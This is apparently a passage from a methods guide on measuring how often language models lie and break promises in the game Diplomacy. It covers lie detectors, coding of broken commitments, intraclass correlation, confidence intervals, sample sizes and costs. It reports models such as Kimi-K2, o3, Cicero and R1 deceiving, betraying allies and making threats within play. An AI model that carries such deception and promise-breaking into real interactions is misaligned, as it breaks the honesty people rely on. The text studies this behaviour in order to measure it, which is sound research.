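Human players can report which of their messages are lies. In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues asked players to label each message they sent as true or false and to mark any they received that seemed deceptive. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues adopted this method in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) for 24 games between people and Cicero, and let players mark anything that felt deceptive, including hedging about an alliance.

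A recipient's suspicion is weak evidence that a message was a lie. Of the 2,276 messages that people sent to other people, senders marked 45 as lies and recipients suspected 162, but only five messages were in both groups.

Whether Cicero looks more treacherous than people depends on whether one counts suspected lies or broken commitments. People thought 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages to them were lies, against 7.1 per cent of those from other people. But when Wongkamjan and colleagues compared messages with orders, they detected a broken commitment in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5 per cent of people's messages to one another.

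These rates are much lower than the 35 to 51 per cent in the harness study, but they are calculated over all messages, most of which contain no promise, while Duffy and colleagues divide by the number of promises. The difference therefore does not show that the 2025 models were less faithful than people or Cicero.

A language model can't report its intentions as a person can. Researchers could ask it whether a message was a lie, but the answer would also be generated text and might not match what produced the message. The harness's private summary of whether the model intends to keep its agreements has the same weakness. The summary is also written after the promise, so a hostile one could reflect a later change of plan.

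Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before the negotiation began, and they logged Cicero's planned moves. They needed these plans to measure persuasion, but a harness could record similar plans to study sincerity. If Italy's draft orders, written just before its promise, already send the army in Tyrolia elsewhere, the promise was probably insincere. If the draft contains the support and only the final orders drop it, Italy probably changed its plan after making the promise. Collecting one draft per seat before each negotiation would add 350 calls to a game of 50 movement phases. It might also change how the models play, because they would analyse the board before making promises.

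Other researchers avoid the question of intention. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) uses a sustainability game in which 20 agents publicly declare what they will do, and it defines deception as a difference between declaration and action. This measure is easy to repeat, but it counts mistakes and changes of mind as deception. Silence is also hard to interpret. In *Age of LLM*, models announced 41 per cent of their tank production but only 14 per cent of their silo building. They may have been concealing the silos, or may have left them out by accident.

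### Comparing messages with orders by program

Wongkamjan and colleagues used a parser rather than a judge model to detect broken commitments. They trained it to translate messages into abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation that records who does what to whom. The parser tries to extract a specific order from a message such as "I will support you there", using information about the sender, the recipient and the position. If that order isn't among the sender's final orders, the program counts a broken commitment. Agreeing to another player's proposal also counts as a commitment.

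This rule is transparent but hard to apply to everyday language. In a check of about 4,800 messages, the detector had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71, so about half of the breaches it reported were false alarms, and it missed 29 per cent of the real ones.

The difference in reported breaches between Cicero and people could arise because the detector is less precise for people. If 65 per cent of the breaches reported for Cicero were real but only 33 per cent of those reported for people, both would have broken a commitment in about 0.5 per cent of their messages. These values are invented, but they roughly fit the overall precision of 0.51. People may well write messages that are harder to parse, so a detector's accuracy should be measured separately for each kind of player.

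The detector also checks only single moves. In one game, a person playing Italy accepted Turkey's offer of an alliance and then deceived Turkey, but the detector found no breach because the agreement named no order. It looks back only one message, so it can miss a plan that two players develop over a long conversation. Like any comparison with final orders, it treats Italy's failed support the same as a deliberate refusal.

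*Should I Trust You?* (2025) presents a later detector, which uses a trained estimate of how good a position is to predict whether a proposal is deceptive. It covers only negotiations about explicit moves. The proposals it flags are usually deceptive, but it misses many lies (high precision, low recall). This suits its purpose of warning a human player. To estimate how often a model lies, a team would also need to know how many lies the detector misses for each model.

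### Coding tactics and checking pledges

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* labels the style of messages. Its eight categories are plans for moves, shared information, reasoning, rapport, apologies, compliments, reassurance and personal thoughts. None covers lies or broken promises, so "Don't worry, your border is safe" counts as reassurance even if the sender then attacks.

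Its validation method is still worth copying in a betrayal study. Three experts, who were also authors, labelled 128 messages and reached an average AC1 of 0.678. The team compared several judge models with the experts, category by category. Clear instructions and examples improved agreement, and the best judge was Qwen3-8B with both. Crowd workers agreed with the experts less than the judge models did, so the people who check a betrayal judge should also know the game well.

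In Softmax's Cogplomacy, players can attach pledges in a fixed form to their messages, promising to keep the peace, support another player or stay out of a province. No judge has to decide whether these pledges count as promises. When a player breaks one, the server records a "STAB" and marks it on the map.

This count can miss betrayals because pledges are optional and nobody checks the free text. A model could make only pledges it will keep and still lie in its letters, so a low stab count could reflect caution about pledges rather than honesty. The results also describe a slightly different game from ordinary Diplomacy, because the public mark may deter some betrayals and a refusal to pledge may make other players suspicious.

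### Separating mistakes from betrayals

A harness can combine these methods without changing the game. A judge model first turns each free-text promise into a fixed record of the sender, recipient, unit, action, due date and any condition. A program then compares this record with the stored replies and orders, and people check a sample of both steps. Instead of choosing only between kept and broken, the program can assign one of five codes:

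- *Kept*: the seat ordered what it had promised, whether or not the order succeeded.
- *Attempted*: the seat tried to keep the promise, but the engine rejected the order.
- *Not tested*: the condition was not met, the partner changed its plan, or a timeout prevented the seat from giving any order.
- *Broken*: the seat gave valid orders that conflicted with the promise or left out the promised action.
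- *Broken as planned*: the same, but a draft written before the promise already conflicted with it.

The codes are most useful for specific promises. For example, they classify Italy's promised support for the attack on Munich as an attempt instead of a betrayal. A human or a judge model still has to decide whether a vague alliance was broken, and whether an attack several phases after a promise with no end date counts as a betrayal.

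Suppose a model makes 100 promises. It keeps 55, attempts 12 and breaks 25, 10 of which it planned to break, and the other 8 go untested. A judge that counts everything except the 55 as broken reports a betrayal rate of 45 per cent. If the attempted and untested promises are excluded, the rate is 31 per cent (25 of 80), or 13 per cent (10 of 80) for planned breaches alone. If the team publishes all five counts for each type of promise, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

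## Variation between games and what counts as one observation

A team that codes the promises in eight games may have several hundred labels. The margin of error around a promise-breaking rate depends on whether the team treats each label or each game as one observation, and counting games instead of labels can make a clear result uncertain.

### Why promises from one game resemble each other

All the promises in a game share the same opponents, opening and earlier conflicts. Suppose France invades Italy in 1904, the two stay at war for ten years, and France breaks most of its peace promises to Italy. In another game, Italy attacks Austria instead, and France keeps nearly every promise on its southern border. In each game, one early decision accounts for dozens of labels. A seat's army size probably also matters, since Duffy and colleagues found that every model except Claude Opus 4 rated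 the other players lower as it gained supply centres.

The intraclass correlation, written rho, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between games. At 0, the outcome of one promise says nothing about the others in the same game. At 1, each game's promises are either all kept or all broken. If every game has m promises, the variance of the overall rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

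Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × rho

The number of promises divided by the design effect gives the number of independent promises that would provide the same information. Assuming 8 games, 40 promises in each and a rho of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 320 promises are equivalent to about 65 independent ones. Forty promises per game is realistic if the harness study kept one promise per movement phase, because a full game has 50 phases, but the true rho is unknown.

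| Rho | Design effect | Independent promises that 320 are worth |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 320 |
| 0.02 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 65 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 25 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 8 |

Coding more promises per game barely helps. With eight games and a rho of 0.1, doubling the promises coded per game from 40 to 80 raises the effective sample size from 65 to 72, and no number of promises can raise it above 80 (8 ÷ 0.1). Doubling the number of games to 16, with 40 promises each, raises it to 131.

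Other evaluations of language models have the same problem when several questions share a source. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction raised the standard error by only 10 per cent.

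Rho varies just as much. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it at 0.74 for school mathematics problems built from the same template and at 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software repository. Rho for promises in Diplomacy could fall anywhere between these values, so a team has to estimate it from its own games.

### Seven copies of one model

Some experiments put the same model in all seven seats, as Duffy and colleagues did when they tested prompts on Devstral-Small. Ten full games of this kind would produce 70 final positions, but not 70 independent trials of the model.

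Once the players own all 34 supply centres, the seven copies average 4.86 centres whichever model is playing, because one copy can gain a centre only if another loses it. The seats' results then have a rho of −1/6, and the design effect is 1 + 6 × (−1/6) = 0. The average has no variance because the rules fix it, so it contains no information about how well the model plays. The same is true of wins, because exactly one of the seven copies wins in every game that has a winner.

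Broken promises tend to spread between seats. If Italy breaks a promise to Austria, Austria has less reason to keep its own promise to Italy. Seven seats making 40 promises each produce 280 promises per game. If promises from different seats resemble each other as much as promises from the same seat, again with a rho of 0.1, the 280 carry about as much information as 10 independent promises, while the 40 from a single seat carry as much as 8. The resemblance between seats is probably weaker, so the other six copies may add more, but they would add six times as much information as a single seat provides only if the seats had no influence on one another.

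The same problem arises when six copies of a model play the opponents. In the persuasion study, each of the 20 trials per method produced six ratings of the persuading player, all from copies of Mistral-Small in the same starting position. Suppose a method succeeds in 30 per cent of these ratings. If all 120 ratings are independent, the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 23 to 39 per cent. If the six ratings in a trial always agree, there are only 20 independent observations and the interval runs from 15 to 52 per cent. Duffy and colleagues show Wilson intervals for their success rates, but do not state how many observations they assumed.

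### The 16-point gap in broken promises

The largest gap between the overall promise-breaking rates in the harness study is the 16 points between Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, with eight games each. To find out whether chance could explain it, a team can calculate one rate per game and run a t test, which divides the gap by its standard error:

t = gap ÷ [standard deviation of the game rates × √(2 ÷ games per model)]

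With eight games per model, the square root is 0.5, and t must exceed 2.14 for the gap to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Duffy and colleagues plot the distribution of the game rates but do not report its standard deviation, so the table shows results for three possible values. The last column gives the rho that would produce each standard deviation with 40 promises per game.

| Assumed standard deviation | t | p | Implied rho |
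|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 points | 3.2 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| 15 points | 2.1 | 0.051 | 0.07 |
| 20 points | 1.6 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The gap passes the threshold only if the standard deviation between games is below 14.9 points. Even if the promises within a game were independent, 40 promises per game would produce a standard deviation of about 8 points by chance alone. A standard deviation of 10 would therefore mean that grudges and wars add little variation between games. A within-game correlation (rho) of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 points and a p-value of about 0.09.

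These calculations assume that both models vary equally from game to game, but Duffy and colleagues report that Kimi-K2's rates varied the least of the four models. If Kimi-K2's standard deviation is 10 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash's is 20, Welch's t test, which allows for unequal spreads, gives a t of 2.0 and a p-value of about 0.07.

Duffy and colleagues take the tight grouping as a sign that Kimi-K2 betrays at a stable rate. Eight games are too few to say much about this. Under the F test for comparing spreads, one model's standard deviation must be more than 2.2 times the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

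The 16-point gap is also the largest among the six possible pairs of the four models. If all four had the same true rate and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one pair passing the 5 per cent threshold would be 26 per cent. The actual chance is somewhat lower, since each model appears in three of the pairs. The Bonferroni correction, a cautious remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the p-value must be below 0.0083. The gap meets this requirement only if the standard deviation is about 10 points or less.

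The gap may well be real, but the printed figures are not enough to establish it. If the public game data include the promise labels, anyone can group them by game and calculate the actual standard deviations. If the data contain only the messages and orders, someone would first have to run the judge models again.

### How widely game scores vary

The spread of game scores can be inferred from the published numbers. Duffy and colleagues report averages over 20 games each of 41.2 ± 3.1 for o3 and 40.6 ± 3.7 for Kimi-K2, but their table does not define the ± values. They also report a gap of 0.65 points between the two models, with a p-value of 0.79. That p-value is consistent with the ± values being 95% confidence intervals, but not standard deviations or standard errors.

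| If the ± value is | Standard error of the gap | t | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The standard deviation of the scores | 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| The standard error of the average | 4.8 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 2.5 | 0.26 | 0.79 |

Half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √20. The standard deviation is therefore 3.1 ÷ 1.96 × √20, or about 7 points, for o3 and about 8.4 points for Kimi-K2. These are estimates from rounded numbers, not published results, although Duffy and colleagues do mention overlapping confidence intervals when they discuss the ranking.

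A standard deviation of 7 or 8 points is large, since only 12 points separate first from last in the ranking. On the same reading, the weakest model, gemma-3-12b, has a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Strong models' scores probably vary more because they sometimes win early and collect a large bonus, while a weak model ends most games with a few centres.

The ranking therefore separates groups of models better than it separates models ranked next to each other. Chance could explain o3's lead over any one of the next five models, down to Llama-3.3-70B at 38.1, because each lead is at most 1.5 standard errors. o3's lead over the seventh model, Qwen3-235B, is 5.8 points, or 3 standard errors. An accurate summary would put the top six models in a leading group without ordering them.

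Some claims need a larger unit than a single game. The correlation of 0.65 between game scores and Chatbot Arena ratings is calculated across 12 models, so the sample size is 12 models, not 240 games. Its approximate 95 per cent interval runs from 0.12 to 0.89, so the two measures are probably related, but the relationship could be weak or very strong.

### Did negotiation shrink o3's lead?

Duffy and colleagues noticed that o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours as it grew. They suspected that these friendships held it back, because a player may hesitate to take territory from allies. To test this, they reran the benchmark for o3 and Kimi-K2 without messages. In those games, o3's lead was 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 with messages.

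Neither p-value tests the difference between the two leads. The following calculation does, assuming 20 games per model in each version and working back from the p-values:

- Without messages, a p-value of 0.021 corresponds to a t of about 2.4, so the standard error of the lead is 3.1 ÷ 2.4, or about 1.3 points.
- With messages, the standard error is about 2.5 points, as in the table above.
- The leads differ by 3.1 − 0.65 = 2.45 points, and the standard error of this difference is √(1.3² + 2.5²), or about 2.8 points.

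The difference is less than one standard error (p ≈ 0.4), with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −3 to 8 points. These games cannot establish whether negotiation deprived o3 of a large lead, made no difference or helped it slightly.

Negotiation may also have made the results less predictable, whichever model it favoured. In games without messages, the standard error of 1.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 4 points, roughly half that of games with messages. If the assumption of 20 games holds, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the F test behind that judgement is unreliable for scores with occasional large win bonuses. The individual scores would quickly confirm or refute this effect.

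### Methods for a small number of games

The simplest sound method is to reduce each game to one number and analyse those numbers. Suppose a model makes 40 promises in each of eight games and breaks 6, 10, 14, 16, 20, 22, 26 and 30 of them. It breaks 45 per cent of its promises overall, but the rate in individual games ranges from 15 to 75 per cent. Three methods give very different margins of error for these data.

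| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Treat all 320 promises as independent | 2.8 points | 40–50% |
| Clustered standard error, multiplied by 1.96 | 6.7 points | 32–58% |
| Eight game rates, multiplied by 2.36 from the t distribution | 7.1 points | 28–62% |

Miller recommends the clustered standard error for questions that come in groups, such as the promises within a Diplomacy game. Here there are eight games with 40 promises each, and at the overall breach rate each game would have 18 broken promises. The team subtracts 18 from the actual number in each game, squares the eight differences, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by 320, the total number of promises. Miller describes the result as a "sliding scale". If the promises within each game are unrelated, it is close to the ordinary standard error, and if they all have the same outcome, each game counts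 as one observation.

This works well for DROP, which has 588 passages. With eight games, it slightly underestimates the standard error, and 1.96 is too small a multiplier because the standard error is itself uncertain. The t distribution gives a larger multiplier that accounts for this uncertainty.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using Miller's approach on small benchmarks. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the multiplier of 1.96 in large samples. They simulated tens of thousands of small test results with known true values and counted how often each method's interval contained the true value. With 100 independent questions, 95 per cent intervals based on the theorem contained it 92.5 per cent of the time, and smaller samples did worse. With grouped questions, the clustered standard error also failed in small samples. They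 did not test t intervals on group averages, so their results are not evidence against the last row of the table.

Game averages have the drawback of counting every game equally, even one in which France is eliminated in 1905 after six promises. A team can instead give each promise equal weight, but this measures something slightly different. The team should choose between the two methods before it sees the results.

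#### Resampling whole games

A cluster bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula. The software draws eight games at random from the original eight, with repeats allowed, and calculates the promise-breaking rate in that sample. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the rates form the interval. The software has to draw whole games, because drawing single promises would again treat them as independent.

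The bootstrap can only reuse the games that were played. If none of the eight contains an early war between France and Germany, no resample will contain one either, and the interval will be too narrow. Qiu tested this with 40 programming tasks from different numbers of repositories. The nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true score 91 per cent of the time with eight repositories, 82 per cent with four, 53 per cent with two and never with one. Part of the shortfall may come from Qiu's method of drawing repositories, which biased the scores by 3 to 4 points. Qiu mentions corrected methods, such as the CR2 standard error and the wild cluster bootstrap, which do better with few groups but still depend on the groups in the sample.

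Another remedy is to take rho from other data. Qiu estimated it on one set of questions, calculated the design effect, and multiplied the ordinary standard error on a different set by the square root of that effect. For scores on single attempts, the intervals then contained the true value 93 to 98 per cent of the time, even when the questions came from few sources. A Diplomacy team could similarly estimate rho from earlier games. But rho differed widely between the systems Qiu examined, so a value from Kimi-K2 may not suit Claude, and an estimate from only eight games would be very rough.

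#### Permutation tests

The permutation test that detects changes in a model's replies can also compare two models' games. The team shuffles the models' names among the games and counts how often the gap between the models, in either direction, is at least as large as the real one. With eight games per model, there are 12,870 ways to assign the names, and a computer can check them all.

With too few games, the test cannot give a low p-value, however large the difference between the models. Three games per model can be divided between the two models in only 20 ways, so even if every game of one model has a higher rate than every game of the other, p is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. With four games per model, the smallest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 70, or about 0.03. If the team played its games in blocks with one game per model, it should swap the model names only within a block. With eight blocks, there are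 256 arrangements and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008.

As with the bootstrap, a permutation test has to shuffle model names by whole game. Promises from the same game tend to be similar because they are shaped by the same wars and alliances. A test that shuffles the names across 640 separate promises ignores this similarity and will often show a significant difference between two identical models.

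#### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the overall promise-breaking rate and the differences between games together. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues use for grouped questions, each game has its own true rate, which varies around the overall rate. A parameter d sets how similar the games are, and rho equals 1 ÷ (d + 1), so a rho of 0.1 corresponds to a d of 9.

The method keeps short games in the analysis without letting them distort the average. Suppose the overall rate is 45 per cent and d is 9. If France makes only two promises in a game and breaks both, the raw rate is 100 per cent, but its estimated rate is only 55 per cent because two promises are little evidence. A game with 30 breaches in 40 promises has a raw rate of 75 per cent and an estimated rate of 69 per cent.

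In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only this method gave intervals with the right coverage for grouped questions at every sample size. The comparison favoured it somewhat, because they generated the main data from the same model that the method assumes. In further tests where the data did not match the method's assumptions, it still generally did at least as well as the methods based on the central limit theorem.

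The method also needs a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and with eight games the prior can affect the answer. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior for d with an average of 1, which corresponds to a rho of 0.5. That prior gives a rho of 0.1 or less a probability of only about 1 in 8,000. A Diplomacy team that copied it would start by assuming that games differ greatly, and could report intervals that are too wide. The team would do better with a prior that allows small values of rho, and should also publish the results under a second prior so that readers can see how much the choice matters.

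## How many games a claim needs, and what they cost

A team that treats each game as one observation can work out in advance how many games it needs. One game can be enough to show that a model has betrayed an ally, but detecting a small difference between two models' promise-breaking rates can take hundreds of games and cost thousands of dollars.

### Comparing two models

*Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers, gives the usual formula for comparing two averages. Applied to Diplomacy, it is

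Games per model = 2 × SD² × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ difference²

SD is the standard deviation of results across games, and the difference is the smallest true gap the team wants to detect. The factor of 2 is there because chance affects both models' averages.

The two z-values come from the normal distribution and depend on how much risk of error the team accepts. A z₁ of 1.960 corresponds to the two-sided 5 per cent level, at which two identical models will appear to differ in 5 per cent of studies. The value of z₂ sets the statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real gap of the chosen size. A z₂ of 0.842 gives 80 per cent power, so the study misses such a gap 20 per cent of the time. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) traces this convention to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm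 as about four times as serious as a missed effect.

Since 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² is 15.7, the formula shortens to

Games per model = 15.7 × SD² ÷ difference²

Halving the difference or doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of games needed. The table applies the formula to promise-breaking rates, again with assumed standard deviations.

| True gap between the models | Games per model, SD 10 | SD 15 | SD 20 |
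|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 points | 7 | 14 | 25 |
| 10 points | 16 | 36 | 63 |
| 5 points | 63 | 142 | 252 |

Using the t distribution adds about one game to the smallest numbers in the table. The harness study had eight games per model, which gives only about an even chance of detecting a true gap of 16 points if the standard deviation is 15 points.

When the number of games is fixed, Miller recommends solving the formula for the smallest gap that the study can reliably detect. For the game scores of o3 and Kimi-K2, the published margins imply standard deviations of about 7 and 8.4 points. Because these differ, the formula uses the sum of their squares in place of 2 × SD². With 20 games per model, a study can reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more. Detecting a 3-point gap takes about 106 games per model. If o3's true lead over Kimi-K2 is the 0.65 points that Duffy and colleagues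 measured, confirming it would take about 2,250 games per model.

Weak models take fewer games to tell apart because their scores vary less. For Mistral-Small and gemma-3-12b, at the bottom of the ranking, 20 games are enough to detect a gap of about 2 points.

### Choosing the difference and the spread

The difference in the formula should be the smallest one that would matter, as Naqvi and colleagues advise. If a model makes 40 promises in a game, a gap of 5 points means two more broken promises per game, and a gap of 16 points means six. A team that would still call two models equally reliable with a gap of two broken promises per game has no reason to pay for 142 games with each.

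A gap reported in an earlier study may be too large to use for planning. Naqvi and colleagues recommend treating published effects as upper bounds, because small studies reach significance mainly when they overestimate. With eight games per model and a standard deviation of 15, an observed gap has to be at least 16 points to pass the 5 per cent threshold. If the true gap is 8 points, every significant result will be at least double the true gap. A second team that plans for a 16-point gap will play 14 games per model, but it needs 56 to detect a gap of 8 points.

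Trial games are more useful for estimating the standard deviation, but a few give only a rough estimate. If eight trial games have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 per cent interval for the true value runs from about 10 to 31 points. Detecting a 10-point gap could then take anywhere from 16 to 147 games per model. A cautious team plans with a value above the estimate, or budgets for extra games in case the standard deviation turns out larger.

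A team that wants to measure the size of a gap, not just show that one exists, may need more games. With 36 games per model and an observed gap of 10 points, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 17 points, so readers can tell which model broke more promises but not whether the difference is small or large. Estimating the gap to within 5 points either way takes about 70 games per model.

### Different claims, different numbers

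The next table shows how many games each claim needs. For claims that involve a promise-breaking rate, it assumes a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Claim | Games needed |
|---|---:|
| The model has betrayed an ally | 1, with a verified record |
| The model's promise-breaking rate is known to within 5 points | About 35 |
| The model betrays an ally in fewer than 5 per cent of games | 59, all without a betrayal |
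| Two models differ, if the true gap is 10 points | 36 per model |
| Each pair among four models differs, if every true gap is at least 10 points | 55 per model |

One game is enough for the first claim only if the record rules out a timeout or a rejected order. A copy of Every's newsletter on the app ElevenReader reports that DeepSeek's R1 opened one game with the message "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." A log of that game would prove that R1 can make such a threat unprompted, but not that it threatens other players more often than o3 does.

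Rankings need more games because they involve many comparisons. With four models there are six pairs, and the Bonferroni correction raises the factor in the formula from 15.7 to 24.2. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, re-analyses a public ranking of language models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant after correction. If the harness ranking's published margins are 95 per cent intervals, none of its 11 gaps between adjacent models is significant after correction, and only two would be significant without it, both narrowly.

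Some claims are about models in general, such as the one in the subtitle of Every's launch article that the best-performing models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". To test whether deceitful models win more, a team would correlate deceit with success across models, so the sample size would be the number of models. With the 18 models that Every listed, a study has 80 per cent power only for correlations of about 0.62 or stronger. *Age of LLM* had 15 models, and the strongest correlation with points per match was −0.35, which was not significant after correction. Detecting a correlation of that size reliably would take about 62 models, however many games each one plays.

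### "Model X never betrayed"

Every claimed in its launch post on the product-launch site Product Hunt that Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone—even when losing". The uncertainty of a claim that something never happened must be calculated differently, because the ordinary standard error is zero when every game has the same result.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive an exact upper limit for medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. Suppose a model betrays an ally in a share p of its games. If the games are independent, the chance that n games in a row contain no betrayal is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

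Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model plays 20 games without betraying an ally, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of games in which it would do so is 13.9 per cent. A model that betrays an ally in about one game in seven would still play 20 games without a betrayal 5 per cent of the time. After five games without a betrayal, the limit is 45 per cent. It takes 59 such games to bring the limit below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent.

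Every ran "dozens of games", according to the newsletter. If that means three dozen, the games had 252 seats in total, or 14 for each of the 18 models if all played equally often. Fourteen games without a betrayal are compatible with a true betrayal rate of up to 19 per cent. Claude may well be less treacherous than o3, but 14 games are too few to show that it "never" betrays. *Age of LLM* has the same problem with its top model, GPT-5.5, which was undefeated but played only seven matches. By the same formula, its true loss rate could be as high as 35 per cent, and *Age of LLM* itself notes the wide interval.

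The limit also assumes that the researchers would have noticed a betrayal. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. If a judge model detects only 70 per cent of the games that contain a betrayal, the limit for 20 games rises from 14 to 20 per cent (13.9 ÷ 0.7).

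How much a Diplomacy game shows about betrayal depends on the model's opportunities to commit it. A model that loses its last supply centre in 1904 has had little chance to betray anyone, and a model without allies has had none. If only eight of the 20 games gave the model an ally within reach, the upper limit on the betrayal rate in those games is 31 per cent.

### What the games cost

Duffy and colleagues put the cost of the 20-game benchmark at $15 for Mistral-Small and $250 for o3, or $0.75 and $12.50 a game. Only one of the seven seats in each game uses the tested model, so a game with o3 in every seat would cost far more, about $83. This estimate assumes that the seven small models in a Mistral-Small game cost the same, about 11 cents each. The six opponents in an o3 game then cost about 64 cents, which leaves $11.86 for o3.

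| Games | One o3 seat, six small opponents | Seven o3 seats |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | $175 | $1,160 |
| 36 | $450 | $2,990 |
| 142 | $1,775 | $11,800 |

A comparison needs these games for both models, so detecting a 5-point gap in promise-breaking between two models priced like o3 would cost about $3,550, even against small opponents.

These are 2025 prices. Providers charge separately for the tokens that a model reads and those that it writes, so the cost of one seat is

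Cost = calls × (input tokens per call × input price + output tokens per call × output price)

The number of calls alone is a poor guide to cost. *When Agents Lie* (2026), a study of deception in repeated games, estimates about $1,685 for 2,520 trials of 200 calls each, or a third of a cent per call on average across three models. An o3 seat with 250 calls cost almost 5 cents per call, about 14 times as much. Part of the difference comes from the models' prices, but Diplomacy prompts are also long and grow as the seat gains units.

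*When Agents Lie* also gives list prices as of July 2026. The following estimates assume 250 calls for the tested seat, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, and use the 2025 price for the small opponents. The token counts are invented, and a team should replace them with averages from its own trial games.

| Tested model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One seat, per game | 142 games, six small opponents | 142 games, seven such seats |
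|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-4-Maverick | $0.20 / $0.60 | $0.63 | $180 | $620 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 / $14 | $8.75 | $1,330 | $8,700 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 / $25 | $19.38 | $2,840 | $19,300 |

The amount of reasoning can change these figures more than the choice of model does. Providers generally bill reasoning as output, even when the user never sees it. If GPT-5.2 writes 6,000 tokens per call instead of 1,500, its seat costs $24.50 a game, more than a Claude Opus 4.6 seat at 1,500 tokens. A fourth negotiation round would also raise the cost, because it would add 50 calls per seat over a full game and lengthen the prompts that follow.

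Games take time as well as money. If the harness calls all seven seats at once, a game has 250 successive steps and takes just over two hours when every step runs to the 30-second limit and none is retried. Every's games lasted up to 36 hours. At that length, 142 games would take about three weeks even with ten running at a time, and a provider is more likely to change a model during a longer study.

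### When to stop playing

The formula assumes that the team fixes the number of games in advance. A team that keeps checking its results and stops when they look convincing will get more false alarms. Suppose two models are identical, and the team tests for a difference after every 20 games per model, up to 100. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm across the five tests is about 14 per cent.

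The simplest stopping rule is to play a fixed number of games. A team that wants to be able to stop early can instead lower the p-value threshold for each test. With five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent. Running out of money is a harmless reason to stop, as long as the team would have stopped at the same point whatever the results.

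Stopping rules also matter for claims of loyalty. A model that betrays an ally in one game in ten has a 59 per cent chance of betraying no one in its first five games. A team that stops and publishes after five such games will make the model look perfectly loyal, whereas playing on until the first betrayal will eventually make nearly any model look treacherous.

### Striking games and repeated tests

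Describing only selected games can mislead readers even when enough games were played. Suppose two models each have a 5 per cent chance of a spectacular betrayal in any game. After 20 games with each, there is a 46 per cent chance that exactly one model has produced such a betrayal. An article about the most memorable games would then present that model as a schemer and the other as a loyal partner, although both had the same chance of betraying.

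The two Kimi-K2 games that Duffy and colleagues describe help show what a number means in play. They would be better evidence of typical behaviour if the team had chosen them at random or by a rule, such as taking the game with the median promise-breaking rate. A team can still describe the most dramatic game if it also reports how many games it searched.

Searching through measurements creates the same problem. The harness study gives betrayal rates for four models and four types of promise, which allows 24 comparisons between pairs of models. If the models were all alike and the tests independent, there would still be a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one significant difference. Correcting for all 24 comparisons roughly doubles the number of games needed to detect a given gap. It is cheaper to choose one main measure before the games begin and report the others as exploratory.

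### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publishing the plan, with a date, before collecting the data. It lets readers check that the team chose its measure and its number of games before it knew the results. For a Diplomacy study, the central part of the plan could be as short as this:

> We will compare the promise-breaking rates of models A and B when each plays France. We will play 36 games with each model, enough to detect a 10-point gap with 80 per cent power if the standard deviation is 15 points. We will calculate one rate per game and run one two-sided t test at the 5 per cent level. We will not test for a difference before the last game.

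The plan should also define what counts as a broken promise and state which games the team will exclude, for example those with too many timeouts. Without an exclusion rule, a team could find a technical reason to drop a single game that contradicts its result.

A preregistered study can still have too few games or a poor judge model. Preregistration also allows changes. If the games vary more than expected, the team can say so and explain what it did differently. But calculating statistical power afterwards from the observed gap isn't useful because, as Naqvi and colleagues point out, it adds no information beyond the p-value.

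### In defence of small studies

Few teams can afford 142 games per model, and a rule against publishing with fewer would have prevented the harness study. Carter and Woolson defend small studies in medicine because they are meant to find treatments worth testing further. A false alarm at that stage leads to another trial rather than widespread use of an ineffective treatment, so they consider a more lenient threshold acceptable. They add that the results would almost always need confirmation in a controlled trial.

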